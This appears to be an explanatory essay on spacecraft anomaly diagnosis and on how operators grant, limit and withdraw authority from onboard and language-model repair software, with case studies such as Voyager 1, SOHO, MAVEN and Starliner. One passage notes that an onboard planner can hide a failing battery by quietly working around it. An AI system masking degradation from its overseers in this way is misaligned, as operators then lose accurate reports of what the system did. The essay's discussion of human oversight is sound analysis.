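People on Earth still carry out nearly all investigations of spacecraft anomalies. A new plan may not help a spacecraft until someone has worked out what went wrong.

Dealing with an anomaly involves four tasks, which need different amounts of knowledge.

| Task | Question | Who usually does it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is something different from what engineers expected? | Onboard monitors; ground teams for slow trends | Seconds to years |
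| Containment | How can the spacecraft stay safe for now? | Onboard fault protection | Seconds to hours |
| Diagnosis | What caused it? | Ground team | Hours to months |
| Lasting repair | What should change, and is the change worth the risk? | Ground team | Days to years |

Software can often contain a problem without knowing its cause. If a heater stops working, fault protection can turn on the backup without determining whether the heater or its switch failed. Engineers who want to use the first heater again have to know which one failed.

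### How a team investigates

Suppose telemetry from a lunar orbiter shows no current in the heater that keeps a propellant line from freezing. The onboard software has already turned on the backup heater, so the ground team has time to investigate. The team first retrieves the measurements the orbiter recorded while behind the Moon, which may be more detailed than those it normally transmits.

The engineers then build a timeline of commands, mode changes and measurements, ordered by the spacecraft's own clock because data can reach the ground hours late and out of sequence. If the heater's current dropped to zero four seconds after a transmitter came on, the two events may share a cause. The team can search years of records to see what the heater did at other times when the transmitter came on.

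Next, the engineers list competing explanations and write down what else should be true if each one is correct. They then look for a measurement that would distinguish between them. If they cannot find one, they may design a harmless command that would produce a different result in each case.

Many missions keep a duplicate of the spacecraft's computer and electronics on the ground. Engineers can disconnect the duplicate's heater, then reconnect it and hold its switch open, and in each case compare the readings with the orbiter's. A match shows that an explanation is possible but does not prove it, because the duplicate has not spent six years in radiation and extreme cold.

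Finally, one engineer writes the repair commands and another checks them. The team runs them on the duplicate, and a manager approves them. Before sending the commands, the team agrees on which readings would show success and what to do if they don't appear. Lunar Trailblazer had no formal team to do this work when its faults began.

### A heater with no current

In the heater's circuit, current passes through a switch and then the heater, and a sensor measures the current. A reading of zero could mean the heater has broken, the switch has stuck open, or the sensor has failed. Suppose engineers estimate the chance of each failure in a given month as follows.

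| Explanation | Chance in a month | Probability after the zero reading | If the line is also cooling | If the line stays warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor stuck at zero | 10 in 10,000 | 77% | 0% | 100% |
| Heater broken | 2 in 10,000 | 15% | 67% | 0% |
| Switch stuck open | 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 33% | 0% |

Each probability is the chance of that failure divided by the combined chance of all the explanations that still fit. At first, a broken sensor is the most likely cause. If the line is cooling, a broken sensor cannot be the whole explanation, and the heater becomes the most likely cause.

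This evidence takes time to arrive. If the line cools by 2 °C an hour and the thermometer reads in steps of half a degree, the first change may take 15 minutes to appear. The table also assumes that only one thing has failed and that the thermometer works. A second thermometer on the same line would make the latter assumption safer.

Ground teams cannot tell a broken heater from a switch stuck open by temperature alone, because both stop the heat. With a voltage sensor between the switch and the heater, they could check whether power gets past the switch. If it does, the switch is closed and the heater is at fault. Without that sensor, the team may never learn which one failed, but a backup heater with its own switch solves the problem either way.

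### How Livingstone diagnosed faults

Livingstone, the diagnosis program in Deep Space 1's Remote Agent, automated this kind of reasoning. Its model listed each component's normal and faulty modes, with an estimate of how likely each fault was. Rules described how each mode would affect the rest of the system.

A model of the heater circuit would include three rules. If the switch is closed and the heater works, current flows. If the sensor works, its reading matches the current. If current flows, the line stays warm. After a command to close the switch, the program predicts a current, but the reading is zero, so the switch, the heater and the sensor cannot all be working. Engineers call a set of assumptions that cannot all be true a conflict.

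Every valid diagnosis must drop at least one assumption from each conflict. The program first tries the most likely candidate, a stuck sensor. But the cooling line produces a second conflict, because the switch and the heater cannot both be working if the line is cold. A stuck sensor does not resolve that conflict, so the program next tries a broken heater, which resolves both.

Conflicts let the program rule out many states without checking each one. A spacecraft with 100 components, each either working or broken, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. The first conflict in the heater circuit eliminates an eighth of them at once, including the state in which everything works.

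Livingstone used broad values such as "zero" or "falling" instead of exact numbers. This kept the model small, but a heater producing 80% of its normal heat could look healthy. To run quickly, the program also kept only the most likely explanations, so it could discard the true one before the evidence for it arrived.

Livingstone flew on Deep Space 1, but the faults it diagnosed there were simulated, as were those that a later version diagnosed on Earth Observing-1. Simulated faults are a fairly weak test of diagnosis, because engineers usually choose faults that are already in the software's model.

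### When the true cause is missing from the model

Suppose one connector supplies power to both the main heater and its backup, and the model leaves the connector out. The connector comes loose. The main heater's current drops to zero, the line cools, and the software turns on the backup. The backup's current is also zero, and the line keeps cooling.

The only explanation in the model is a broken heater or stuck switch on each side. With the figures above, the chance of both sides failing in the same month is (3/10,000)², or about 1 in 11 million. If the chance of a loose connector were 1 in 100,000, it would be about 110 times as likely as the double failure. The program would still report the double failure, because nothing else in its model fits.

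An engineer would probably distrust such a coincidence and look for something the two heaters share. Programmers can build some of this caution into the software by having it raise a warning when its best explanation is extremely unlikely, or by giving each component an "unknown" mode that is compatible with any reading. The software can then report that it has no good explanation, but it still cannot identify the connector or choose a repair.

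People can also overlook the true cause of a fault. In 2004, two small heaters in Voyager 1's main roll thrusters lost power. Engineers concluded that the heaters had broken and probably could not be fixed, so they relied on the backup thrusters for two decades. NASA reports that when residue began to clog the backups, the team re-examined the failure. One engineer suspected that a disturbance in the power circuit had in effect flipped a switch to the wrong position. The team sent commands to flip it back and watched the results on 20 March 2025. Within 20 minutes, the heaters' temperature rose sharply.

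The engineers' conclusion in 2004 was reasonable, and they had little need to test it because the backup thrusters worked well. Human diagnosis helped here because someone could come up with a new explanation 21 years later, whereas a fixed onboard model would have kept the old one until people changed it.

### Voyager 1's broken memory chip

When Voyager 1 stopped returning usable data on 14 November 2023, its engineers had very little evidence, because the radio signal carried only a repeating pattern of ones and zeros. But the signal's arrival meant that the spacecraft had power and was pointing at Earth, so the team suspected an onboard computer (Roeder, 2024, *Termination Shock*).

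The most likely cause was a fault in the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages measurements for transmission. By mid-December the team had ruled out other possibilities and had tried to restart this computer, without success. Engineers had to wait 45 hours for the result of each command. NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* adds that they had to consult decades-old documents to predict what a new command might do.

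About a dozen people worked on Voyager, many of them part-time, and none was a flight-software engineer. JPL assembled a special team from across the laboratory and brought at least two people out of retirement. The team searched old circuit diagrams and memos. Relatives of former staff offered boxes of papers from their garages.

On 1 March 2024 the team sent a command that made the computer resume its program from a different point. Two days later, part of the reply looked different from the rest. An engineer with the Deep Space Network decoded it and found a copy of the computer's memory, about 3% of which was corrupted. EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* attributes the corruption to a chip that stored one bit in each of 256 memory words. That is 3.1% of the computer's 8,192 words, which fits the readout.

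One earlier possibility was that a cosmic particle had flipped a bit in the memory, according to Scientific American's *Voyager 1's Immortal Interstellar Requiem*. Rewriting the memory corrects a flipped bit but not a dead chip, so the distinction matters. The team never established whether a particle had destroyed the chip or it had worn out after 46 years, and did not need to, because the repair was the same either way.

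The team could not make the obvious repair, switching to the backup computer, because its memory had failed in 1981. They instead had to move the affected code to healthy memory, but no single free space was large enough to hold it. Engineers divided the code into sections, stored them in different places, adjusted them to work together and corrected every reference to the old locations (NASA, 2024). They first sent the code that packages engineering data, on 18 April. On 20 April they could check the spacecraft's health for the first time in five months.

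The team could not run the usual tests on the new code because it had no duplicate computer, simulator or programming tools for the 1970s hardware. It checked the code "by inspection only", JPL's Jeff Mellstrom told EEJournal. The risk was probably acceptable because this computer only packaged data, while separate computers handled commands and pointing. A mistake would most likely have left the data as useless as before.

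Voyager 1 is good evidence that people can solve a problem nobody prepared for. It is weaker evidence about modern spacecraft, because engineers can often automate the response to a failure they foresee, for example by including software that finds and avoids bad memory.

The case also shows that useful evidence can be both on Earth and on the spacecraft. The documents and experienced engineers were on Earth, but the decisive evidence, the memory contents, was on the spacecraft, and the ground team waited more than three months to see it. The ground team also loses knowledge as people retire or die. Suzanne Dodd, Voyager's project manager, told Roeder that written records "can't capture everything that you've learnt".

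### SOHO's stopped gyroscope

In June 1998, operators lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory run by ESA and NASA, when it was about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Signals took only five seconds each way, and the operators had the evidence they needed but misread it.

In safe mode, SOHO's control electronics used gyroscope A to keep the satellite from rolling. A separate monitor used gyroscope B to detect excessive roll. On 24 June, operators had left gyroscope B on a setting that multiplied its readings by 20, so the monitor put SOHO into safe mode needlessly. The operators found and corrected that mistake but did not notice that a revised command procedure had left gyroscope A switched off.

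Gyroscope A no longer measured anything, but its output contained a small constant error. The control electronics treated the error as a slow roll and fired thrusters to cancel it. The reading did not change, so the thrusters kept firing and SOHO rolled faster and faster. Gyroscope B measured the real roll, and the monitor triggered safe mode again.

Gyroscope A now indicated almost no roll, while gyroscope B indicated a fast one. The operators decided that B had failed and switched it off. The roll grew until SOHO could no longer face the Sun, and it lost power and contact soon after midnight, US Eastern time, on 25 June. The joint ESA and NASA investigation board found that the operators could have prevented the loss at any time over more than five hours by checking whether gyroscope A was spinning. Radar located the satellite in July, and controllers had it pointing at the Sun again in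 September.

Gyroscope B was easy to suspect because it had caused a false alarm a few hours earlier. The Sun sensors gave no early warning, because a satellite rolling around the line to the Sun keeps the Sun in the same place in their view. The operators were also working to a compressed schedule, which the board criticised, and trying to return to normal operations quickly.

A simple diagnosis program might well have done better than SOHO's operators. If it had tracked every command, its model would have listed gyroscope A as switched off, and it would have ignored the reading. But if its programmers had assumed that safe mode always restarts gyroscope A, the program would have made the same mistake as the operators. Misleading sensors are therefore a poor reason to prefer people to software. Both need an independent check, which SOHO's operators had time to make but did not.

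### MAVEN and the time that safe mode buys

The case for diagnosing faults on the ground depends heavily on safe mode lasting long enough for people to find the cause, which it usually does. MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that studied the atmosphere of Mars, entered safe mode when its rotation sensor malfunctioned. NASA reports that it left safe mode the next day, using the stars for pointing so that the sensor could stay off.

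On 6 December 2025, MAVEN passed behind Mars in apparently good health. It should have reappeared 20 to 30 minutes later, but the Deep Space Network detected no signal. Engineers later found fragments of data in recordings made for a radio science experiment. According to CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026), these showed the spacecraft rotating 2.7 times a minute. MAVEN normally kept its solar panels towards the Sun and did not spin.

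According to NASA, the fragments also showed that MAVEN was in safe mode. Its software had detected a problem and responded, but because the spacecraft was spinning, it could not collect enough sunlight or keep its antenna pointed at Earth. Kuthunur (2026) reports in *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.'* that the batteries probably ran out within several hours.

A command and its reply took roughly 40 minutes at that time, because Mars was nearly on the far side of the Sun. The signal delay alone would have left time to act. Diagnosis was much slower, because the evidence of the spin was hard to find in recordings. NASA had publicly described the unexpected rotation by mid-December, but by then the batteries had probably been empty for days. Controllers sent commands to restart the computer without knowing whether MAVEN could receive them. The Curiosity rover looked for the orbiter twice and did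 not find it, and from 29 December to 16 January the Sun prevented all communication with Mars (Bartels, 2026, *Mars orbiter MAVEN is lost, NASA confirms*).

In June 2026, NASA's review board judged MAVEN beyond recovery. It had not found the root cause and planned to issue its final report later in the year. The board was also examining whether similar equipment could endanger other missions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *NASA Officially Ends the MAVEN Mission Months After Losing Contact* (2026).

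The tracking data suggested that MAVEN's orbit had changed as well as its rotation. Reaction wheels can turn a spacecraft but cannot change its orbit, so something probably pushed it, such as a thruster, leaking gas or an impact. If a thruster valve stuck open, onboard software might have saved the spacecraft by closing off the thruster and then cancelling the spin, but probably nothing could have saved it if a tank burst. Until the cause is known, MAVEN is evidence that ground diagnosis can be too slow, but not that onboard diagnosis would have worked.

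Even a safe mode that works perfectly can take up too much time on some missions. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) considers a battery-powered lander on Jupiter's moon Europa that could communicate with Earth for only about 40 of every 85 hours. If the battery held enough energy for 20 days, each two-day wait for help could use up as much as a tenth of the mission. On such a mission, onboard diagnosis can be worthwhile even if it isn't as good as the ground team's.

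### When a repair could destroy the spacecraft

Even when a ground team knows the likely cause of a fault, it must still decide whether to attempt a repair. To restore the heaters on Voyager 1's long-unused thrusters in 2025, the team had to turn the thrusters on while they were still cold. If the spacecraft drifted too far from its guide star, its software would fire them automatically, and firing them cold could cause a small explosion. The team first pointed the spacecraft as precisely as it could to make a firing less likely. It would not learn the result for more than 23 hours.

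Doing nothing was also risky, because the thrusters in use could clog completely by the autumn, and the only antenna powerful enough to command Voyager was due to go offline on 4 May for months of upgrades. Suppose there was an even chance that the working thrusters would fail, ending the mission, and an even chance that the repair would provide a replacement. If the attempt itself were harmless, it would raise the mission's chance of survival from 50% to 75%. A one-in-three chance of destroying the spacecraft would bring that back down to 50%, so the attempt would be worth making at any lower risk.

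Software could do this calculation as easily as a person, but the numbers it needs are hard to get because nobody has a record of how often 48-year-old thrusters explode when they fire cold. Engineers had to estimate the risk from their knowledge of the design, and managers had to decide whether the mission's remaining science justified it. The argument for leaving the decision to people is much weaker for routine repairs, such as restarting a program, where failures are common enough to measure and a wrong choice does little harm.

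### Learned monitors

Much recent work on machine learning aims to improve anomaly detection. A fixed threshold works well for a known fault but may miss slow wear or an unusual combination of readings that are each within their limits. A learned monitor instead builds a statistical model of normal telemetry and flags departures from it.

In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on recorded data from four reaction wheels on an ESA Earth-observation satellite. The network compressed and then reconstructed short stretches of telemetry, each with 16 readings from 16 channels. It had learned from about 850,000 normal stretches, so a large reconstruction error meant that something was unusual.

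The researchers tested the network by adding five kinds of artificial disturbance, including noise, spikes and sudden steps. They measured how often a disturbed stretch of data received a higher error score than a normal one. A perfect detector would score 1 and a random one 0.5, and the network scored between 0.97 and 1. They set its alarm threshold so that fewer than one normal stretch in 1,000 would trigger an alarm.

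That rate could still be too high in service. If the satellite took one reading a second and the network checked each 16-second stretch, it would make 5,400 checks a day and could raise up to five false alarms. At that upper limit, a satellite with one real wheel fault a year would have almost 2,000 false alarms for each real fault. A persistence filter would help if the errors were independent. The disturbances were also large, with as much energy as the normal signal, whereas a bearing that is starting to wear might change the readings only slightly.

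The network ran on the ground, and its performance in flight has not been demonstrated. Its most useful feature for an anomaly team may be an added calculation that estimates which wheel is affected and the type of disturbance. This narrows the search, but an unusual pattern in one wheel's data could still come from the wheel, its sensor or the electronics that read the sensor.

### Diagnosis and repair with language models

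Touma and colleagues combined a language model with more traditional diagnosis. In their system for an icy-moon lander, the program MONSID compares the hardware's behaviour with a model, much as Livingstone did, and identifies the likely source of a fault. Other software then chooses a recovery, from a simple retry to recalibrating a damaged robotic arm. Language models help interpret the scene and choose scientific targets. The team tested the system on a lander and arm at JPL, using deliberately introduced anomalies. Real hardware made these tests more realistic than a pure simulation, but they did not expose the arm to Europa's cold and radiation.

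Repair agents can also write new code. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents on the ground to repair software on a simulated constellation of 16 to 64 satellites. The agents read the source code, requested observations from the satellites, and decided whether a program needed new code, a restart or a restored setting. They tested each code change, then sent it during a simulated contact. They could send one repair while still working on the next, which mattered because the first contact had only 90 seconds left.

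The agents restored 192 of 224 faulty programs (86%) within ten minutes. The best of six other methods restored 124 (55%). The software came from F Prime, NASA's open-source flight software, and ran as real programs on a ground computer, but the orbits and radio links were simulated.

The 224 programs had only five distinct faults among them, which the researchers had planted. A correct repair to one version could therefore restore many satellites, so the 86% is not a success rate for 224 different diagnoses. The agents also had the source code, a description of what each program should do, and tests that showed whether a repair worked. A separate updating program on each satellite could always install the new code. Software faults on a modern constellation may often meet these conditions, so the result is promising for repairing them. It is weaker evidence for hardware faults, such as a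 failing chip or a leaking valve.

Arguments for ground diagnosis often combine the question of where to diagnose a fault with the question of whether a person or a program should do it. SatMend's agents, which worked on Earth, show that the two are separate. Archives, design documents and powerful computers are reasons to diagnose on the ground, but programs can use them too. Agents that could search Voyager's archive in minutes might have saved the 2024 team weeks of reading. The agents would still have waited 45 hours for the result of each command and had no simulator to test the patch on.

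## How authority is granted, limited and taken back

Software that can write a repair, such as SatMend's agents, still needs permission to install it. Engineers usually keep that permission separate from the software, so operators can widen, narrow or withdraw it without rewriting the code.

### Six controls on one program

Suppose a lunar orbiter carries a new program that calculates its own orbit corrections. The ground team can control it in six ways.

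| Control | On the orbiter | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enable flag | A stored setting allows or blocks the program's burns, although it calculates them either way | A computer reset may restore an old setting |
| Arming command | One command readies the thrusters and a separate one fires them | Someone may leave the thrusters armed |
| Limit | Each burn can change the speed by at most 11 millimetres a second, with at most two burns a week | A real emergency may need a larger burn |
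| Expiry time | Permission lapses after two weeks unless operators renew it | The orbiter may lose a function it needs |
| Approval point | The program sends its plan to the ground and waits for a reply | The reply may come too late |
| Software update | Operators replace the program | New code has no record in flight |

Controls that limit an onboard program are more reliable when they are kept outside it, as on the French satellite Demeter, because a bug in the program's arithmetic could also break a check inside it.

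A limit and an expiry time together cap the damage a faulty program can do while nobody is in contact with it. In two weeks the orbiter could make four burns totalling at most 44 millimetres a second. For a 1,000-kilogram spacecraft with a specific impulse of 220 seconds, these would use about 20 grams of propellant. But if all four burns were in the same direction, the orbiter would drift more than 11 kilometres a day from its predicted position, which could ruin a week of observations even though the burns used little propellant.

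Operators also have to decide what should happen when permission runs out. Many satellites can coast for months without harm, but in a low lunar orbit the Moon's uneven gravity can bring down a satellite that makes no corrections. A small satellite that Apollo 16 released in 1972 hit the surface after about five weeks. In such an orbit, an expiry time meant as a safeguard could lead to a crash if a broken radio kept operators from renewing the permission.

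A reset can also return an enable flag to an old value, as happened with Lunar Trailblazer's solar-array setting, so engineers need to choose and test the setting that the software returns to after a reset.

A software update can grant more authority than any flag, because new code can also change the limits. Ono and colleagues propose highly adaptive spacecraft for the outer solar system, with designs that engineers never freeze. Software could rewire a programmable chip in flight or reshape an antenna's beam, whereas it cannot change the shape of a conventional dish. On such a spacecraft, engineers would have to put the limits and the command receiver where the adaptive software cannot alter them.

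### From simulation to routine use

Teams usually give a program authority in stages. They test it in simulation, then run it in flight without letting it control the spacecraft, which engineers call shadow mode. Next they let it act within tight limits, which they relax as it builds a track record. Demeter's software spent nine months in shadow mode before its first burn. Perseverance's planner could at first change only the timing of activities, and later could also change their order.

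In shadow mode, the orbiter's program would calculate each burn, but the orbiter would perform the one the ground team planned. If the team chose 8 millimetres a second and the program calculated 80, the team would find the error without the orbiter making the wrong burn. The program would also run on the real computer with real sensor data, which a simulation can only imitate.

Shadow mode does not test how a program reacts to its own actions. If the program tends to overcorrect, each later burn has to undo part of the one before it. That pattern may never appear in shadow mode, because each calculation starts from the path that the ground team's burns produced. A trial can also end before anything unusual happens. The magnetic storm that stopped Demeter's software came in December 2006, about 20 months after the satellite left shadow mode.

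A simple rule shows how much a clean record proves. If a program makes *N* independent decisions and none is harmful, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful decisions is below about

3 / *N*

Demeter made 219 burns and none was harmful, which puts the rate of harmful burns below about 1.4%. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would have taken about 3,000 burns without a harmful one, or almost 60 years at the satellite's actual pace. Flight experience alone can therefore rarely justify giving software routine authority. Limits on that authority partly compensate for the missing evidence, because a mission can tolerate more mistakes when each one does little harm.

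Operators should also be able to move a program back a stage. After a substantial update, the program's earlier record no longer fully applies, so a careful team would return the program to shadow mode or tighter limits.

### Stating goals and predicting what software will do

Operators can set these controls well only if they understand what the software is likely to do and what it has done. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues at JPL, 2022) studies this problem using a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. A command and its reply would take more than eight hours, and each close flyby of Triton would be short.

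In one of eight scenarios, the spacecraft is mapping Triton when its software detects a plume erupting from the surface. The software interrupts the mapping, observes the plume with two cameras and a spectrometer, and then replans the mapping to lose as little coverage as possible. In another scenario, fault protection stops a camera observation during an engine burn because the spacecraft is using too much power, and the planner reschedules the observation.

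Operators would first need tools that let scientists enter goals, priorities and conditions, such as photographing a plume only if it is still active. Scientists would also define progress, for instance by counting a campaign as complete after ten plumes. An onboard planner needs to have the relationships between goals specified in advance, but mission teams rarely write these down because they settle such questions in meetings.

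To predict the spacecraft's behaviour, engineers would enter everything that might vary, such as how long an activity takes or how likely a camera is to reset. A program would draw a random value for each, simulate the flyby, and repeat this thousands of times. It would then group similar outcomes and show how likely each group was.

Afterwards, operators would compare the telemetry with the group of predictions that fitted it best. The radio link from Neptune could not carry every image the software had examined, so another program would estimate the missing information. If the software reported no plumes, either there were none or someone had set its detection threshold too high.

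Suppose a plume is visible on 30% of passes, a working detector finds 90% of visible plumes, and engineers initially estimate a 5% chance that the detector's threshold is badly set. A working detector then reports nothing on 73% of passes, while one with a bad threshold reports nothing on every pass.

| Passes with no plume reported | Probability of a bad threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 20% |
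| 10 | 55% |

Operators could therefore start to suspect the detector without receiving any images. But the result depends heavily on the first assumption, and nobody knows how often Triton's plumes erupt.

### What operators made of the tools

Six people, four from JPL flight projects and two from the research team, tried mock-ups of these tools over three days. They had to add an observation of a newly discovered plume to an existing plan, send the plan, and then work out what the spacecraft had done. The researchers added a camera reset, after which the spacecraft photographed the less important of two earlier targets and missed the other.

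The participants generally completed their tasks. With the tools, they kept every observation and debated the ranking, whereas scientists planning a fixed sequence debate which observations to leave out. When adding one observation cut the chance that an older one would be carried out from almost 100% to 70%, the scientist who had requested the older one felt that it had been compromised. The group then discussed ways to avoid relying on the autonomy at all.

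The participants learned only late in the process that the detailed simulations gave a 2% chance of completing all three observations. One scientist said that by then a team might have spent a month on "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing".

Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, describe how a planner can also hide a failing part by working around it. If a battery loses a tenth of its capacity, the planner may drop one minor image and complete everything else on time. Operators who check only whether the important goals succeeded would miss the decline, so they still have to inspect the battery itself. Small differences in the spacecraft's condition can also make one normal day very different from another, which makes a real anomaly harder to recognise.

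The researchers recommend a new role, the autonomy engineer, who knows both the onboard software and traditional operations and can explain one in terms of the other. They consider gaining users' trust one of the largest barriers to adopting onboard autonomy. They also report that a simulation covering several days and flybys "largely validated" their approach.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The 2022 trial was small, a member of the research team operated the mock-ups for the participants, and two of the six already knew the scenario. The trial shows that experienced operators can follow such a process. Neither paper measures how often operators trusted a bad decision or rejected a good one, and a mission team would need to know that before relaxing its limits.

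### Starliner's wrong clock

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule designed to take astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital flight on 20 December 2019, without a crew. The capsule was supposed to set its mission clock from its rocket. According to NASA, a coding error made it do so before the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. As a result, the capsule's clock was about 11 hours wrong.

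After separating from the rocket, Starliner needed an engine burn to reach a stable orbit. Its software timed the burn by a clock that was wrong, so the burn did not happen on time. The software also fired small thrusters repeatedly to hold the capsule's orientation more precisely than that stage of the flight required.

Controllers saw the problem and tried to command the burn themselves, but an intermittent fault on the forward link, which carries signals from the ground to the spacecraft, delayed them. Boeing officials said that interference from cellphone towers may have made this worse, according to Insurance Journal's *NASA Says Software Errors May Have Doomed Boeing Starliner Flight Test* (2020). Controllers got Starliner into a stable orbit, but by then it had used too much fuel to reach the station, as Aerospace America reports. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch instead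 of eight.

The ground had full authority over Starliner throughout, and signals took a fraction of a second to arrive. The problem was the wait for a usable link, *w* in the inequality *T* > *w* + 2*d* + *h*. Designers often estimate this wait from the contact schedule, but an override also has to work when the link is faulty, and a spacecraft in trouble is more likely than usual to have one.

The clock error prompted engineers to review the software for other phases of the flight, and they found a mistake in the sequence for separating the crew capsule from its service module. This time the ground team had enough time to correct the mistake before the separation, which went as planned. According to Via Satellite (2020), the joint investigation found that ground intervention prevented the loss of the vehicle in both cases.

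The Starliner flight is therefore a reason to keep an override, but not to rely on one. A simple onboard check could have caught the error sooner, without a radio link, because a capsule that has just separated from its rocket cannot be 11 hours into its flight. Better testing could have found the error before launch. Douglas Loverro, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, said "our NASA oversight was insufficient". The completed review made 80 recommendations, according to AVweb's *NASA, Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review*.

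### When people are on board

Astronauts can take control without a radio link. NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems*, which sets general rules for crewed spacecraft, requires that the crew be able to manually override high-level automation, including automatic aborts and mode changes. It makes an exception where switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

The rules also require that ground operators be able to monitor and operate a system remotely where the mission needs it, or where doing so would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. But the spacecraft must not depend on the ground for functions whose loss would be catastrophic.

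A crew on Starliner could probably have started the missed burn in time if they had noticed that the clock was wrong, but displays that used the same clock could have misled them. Crew overrides need an independent source of information as much as automatic ones do.

### The dispute over wider delegation

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to fly one mission without any commands from the ground. Wall (2026) reports in *Without a single command from the ground* that AstroForge's satellite Autonomy-1 is due to launch in early 2027 on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. After separation, the satellite will send telemetry and scientific data to Earth, but AstroForge intends to send nothing back. The company's decision-making software, Solo, runs on top of conventional flight software. Solo is due to fly first in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a mission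 to a near-Earth asteroid.

AstroForge's main reason for using onboard autonomy is cost, because it hopes to operate many probes at once and a separate team for each would be expensive. Remote Agent cost $8 million, and the Autonomous Sciencecraft saved about $1 million a year. At those figures, a single mission would need eight years to recover its investment, while a company with 20 similar probes would need about five months.

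AstroForge can achieve these savings without repeating the mistake of NASA's 2005 DART, which had no command receiver. The company can promise to send no commands and still carry a working receiver. If it had to use the receiver, the demonstration would fail but the satellite might survive. AstroForge has already lost its asteroid probe Odin, which had communication problems after launch in February 2025. Those problems are a reason both to want software that can work without ground help and to test it gradually.

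Larger operators have a similar motive because of staffing. Halliwell (2026) argues in *AI is ready to run spacecraft* that constellations will become harder for people to run as they grow. NASA makes a related case for its onboard navigation system, AstroNav, saying that deep-space navigation now needs "a standing army of people" and almost constant contact with ground stations. It plans to test AstroNav on a mission to lunar orbit in late 2027.

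Autonomy also creates work, because people have to maintain the models, study the predictions and explain the software's decisions. A small team that rarely intervenes may be out of practice when it has to take back control after a fault.

Ono and colleagues give a different reason for delegating more decisions to spacecraft. NASA explored Mars with 22 missions, each building on earlier ones, but a flight to Saturn's moons takes about ten years. If each mission also took ten years to design and waited for the previous one's results, four missions would take 80 years. The researchers would rather send one spacecraft that starts with simple tasks, learns about its surroundings, and then takes on harder tasks.

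Some of their examples also support ground control. They cite Bennu's unexpected boulders, but people on Earth had time to choose a different navigation method for OSIRIS-REx. They also cite the plume that Cassini found at Saturn's moon Enceladus, but people decided to fly the spacecraft through it. Both cases show that a spacecraft should be adaptable, but not that it should choose the changes itself. Their case for onboard choice is much stronger for a probe descending through a vent on Enceladus, where the passage might be narrower than expected, with no time to consult operators on Earth.

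More cautious engineers would leave only well-understood, urgent faults to onboard software, much as Morgan's rule at JPL does. A well-understood fault has a known remedy, which engineers can test by causing the fault on purpose.

The two sides disagree most about testing. Ono and colleagues accept that no single test can verify adaptability. They would test the spacecraft in many representative scenarios, assuming that if it copes with enough of them, it will probably cope with related situations nobody foresaw. That assumption is reasonable for a familiar task in slightly different terrain, but much less convincing for a fault whose cause is missing from every scenario, such as the loose connector that a diagnosis program cannot consider. Ono and colleagues also acknowledge that adaptability requires extra mass, power, computing and design effort, and recommend it only where the surroundings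 are very uncertain.

People remain responsible under either approach. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise those companies continuously. A regulator can supervise an autonomous satellite partly through its telemetry and partly through limits in its licence, much as SpaceX sets a risk threshold and lets Starlink's software choose the burns. But if the satellite cannot receive commands, no one on the ground can change those limits after launch or warn it that another satellite is about to cross its path.
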